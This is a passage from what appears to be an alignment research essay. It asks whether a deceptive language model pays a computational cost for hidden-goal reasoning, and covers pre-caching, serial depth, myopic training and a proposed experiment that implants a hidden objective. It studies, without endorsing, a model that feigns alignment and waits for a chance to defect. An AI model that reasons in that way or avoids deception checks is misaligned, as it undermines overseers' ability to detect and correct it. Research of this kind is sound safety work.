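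With $m$ tokens between revisions, the program in the example above takes $10/m+1$ steps per token. That is 1.1 steps if it revises every 100 tokens and 2 if it revises every ten. The honest program takes less computation only when this figure exceeds five, which requires a revision more often than every 2.5 tokens. Few texts change that fast. Developers can make each revision take more computation, however. *Deception I ain't got time for that* argues that checks for deception force a deceptive program to use computation to avoid them, and a varied set of checks would make each judgement harder and more frequent.

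Reuse also has to arise through training, which rewards pre-caching only where it lowers loss at later positions. Working out what training rewards improves the deceptive model's later outputs, so the gradient would favour doing it once and storing the result. Checking for a chance to defect never improves an output in training, because the answer there is always to carry on. Training therefore doesn't reward doing that check efficiently, and should gradually remove it if it uses noticeable resources. Circuit sharing could still preserve the check if the same weights do something useful elsewhere, such as working out who is speaking and what they know.

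Serial depth sets a firmer limit, because a standard transformer's whole chain of hidden reasoning must fit into one pass through the layers unless the model writes some of it down. If a conclusion forms in a late layer, later positions have few layers left to use it, as in the two-step questions that models failed. The inability of these networks to multiply long numbers in one pass is weak evidence against deception without written reasoning, though some people consider it strong. Long multiplication needs many dependent steps, while "I want coins, training would change me if I took them now, so I'll wait" needs only a few. The limit matters more for detailed plans, and the recurrent and looped designs described earlier relax it.

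The last reply is that most of the reuse measured in small models looks incidental, since myopically trained GPT-2 kept 94% of the benefit of context. That is evidence about why results end up in the cache, but it has little bearing on how much computation they take. Sharing a breadcrumb takes even less extra computation than sharing a pre-cached feature, because the column needed the breadcrumb anyway. The reply would help only if hidden-goal reasoning were unlikely to arise as a by-product of predicting the next token. That seems plausible for most text, although a model that predicts the speech of a deceitful character has to represent something similar. The myopia gap also grew with size in the Pythia models, so results from a 124-million-parameter network are weak evidence about current models.

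Together, the replies reduce the penalty below what the third premise implies, but not to zero. The largest remaining part comes from the computation needed to keep checking for an opportunity, which a model can't do once and reuse.

### The case for myopic models

Myopic training would directly reduce this saving. It removes the gradient that trains a column to compute anything for later tokens, so a network that used a conclusion about its hidden goals would have to compute most of it at the token where it was needed. Wu and colleagues propose myopic training for a related reason. They suggest that myopic transformers may be safer or easier to interpret, because everything computed in a column serves the prediction of the next token. Someone inspecting a column wouldn't have to ask whether a puzzling feature helped predict a token 5,000 places later.

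They give filler tokens as an example, since their myopic models failed to use extra padding in multiplication problems. They also suggest, more modestly, that software could switch to a locally myopic model at tokens where immediate accuracy matters most, or near the end of a text, where little text remains to prepare for.

The proposal would worsen a model's performance by the myopia gap, and a developer competing on capability is unlikely to accept that loss for a whole model, especially if the gap keeps growing with model size. Circuit sharing also limits the interpretability benefit, because it persists under myopic training and still puts features in columns that don't need them.

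Alignment researchers have debated in online forums how far language models are myopic already, and much of the disagreement comes from the word. It has at least three senses:

- The model doesn't think about the future. Neither ordinary nor myopic training produces this. To predict the next move in a chess game, a model benefits from working out the replies several moves ahead.
- The model doesn't give up accuracy on this token to improve accuracy on later ones. Ordinary training fails this test, and myopic training is designed to pass it.
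- The model doesn't choose its output for the effect that output will have. Ordinary pre-training already encourages this, because the training text is fixed in advance and no prediction can change what comes next.

The objection to the safety case is that myopic training changes only the second of these, while worries about hidden goals mostly concern the third. Even if a model computes nothing for the benefit of later columns, it can still write a token because of what will follow from it.

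Reinforcement learning rewards a whole response, so it strengthens early token choices that led to a good ending. Cutting the gradient between columns doesn't remove this effect, because the credit reaches each token through that token's own probability. Myopic training could therefore make the model's internal computation easier to trace without making its behaviour any less directed at later outcomes. A myopic training objective also doesn't guarantee a myopic model, because training can produce networks whose goals differ from that objective.

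### The missing measurement

No published experiment appears to have measured how much computation goal-directed reasoning takes when a model spreads it over a context. The nearest results are for other kinds of thinking. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate, without written reasoning, on maths problems that take people 3.5 minutes. The length of problem that models could solve at this rate had been doubling every nine months. That suggests models have growing room for a few steps of hidden reasoning, but a maths problem doesn't require a model to pursue one goal while appearing to pursue another. Baherwani and colleagues discuss research on hidden objectives alongside research on invisible reasoning, but their own filler experiments use tasks such as arithmetic and reading code.

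This could be tested directly with existing methods. As Baherwani and colleagues note, other researchers have implanted deceptive behaviour in models and found that it persists through safety training. A test could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, give one a hidden objective that calls for different behaviour under rare conditions, and compare their losses on contexts of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. The difference per token should stay the same at every length if the model reasons about its objective afresh at each token, and should fall towards the loss from reading a stored conclusion if it reuses that reasoning. Blocking attention to the early columns would then show whether later ones depended on a stored conclusion, and a third, myopically trained copy would show how much of the reduction came from pre-caching.

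The weak point of this design is the implanted objective. A model might learn it as a simple trigger, such as a particular date in the prompt, which takes almost no reasoning to check. The experiment would then measure how much computation the model needs to recognise a date, and a small difference in loss would be weak evidence about a model that had to judge for itself whether anyone was watching.
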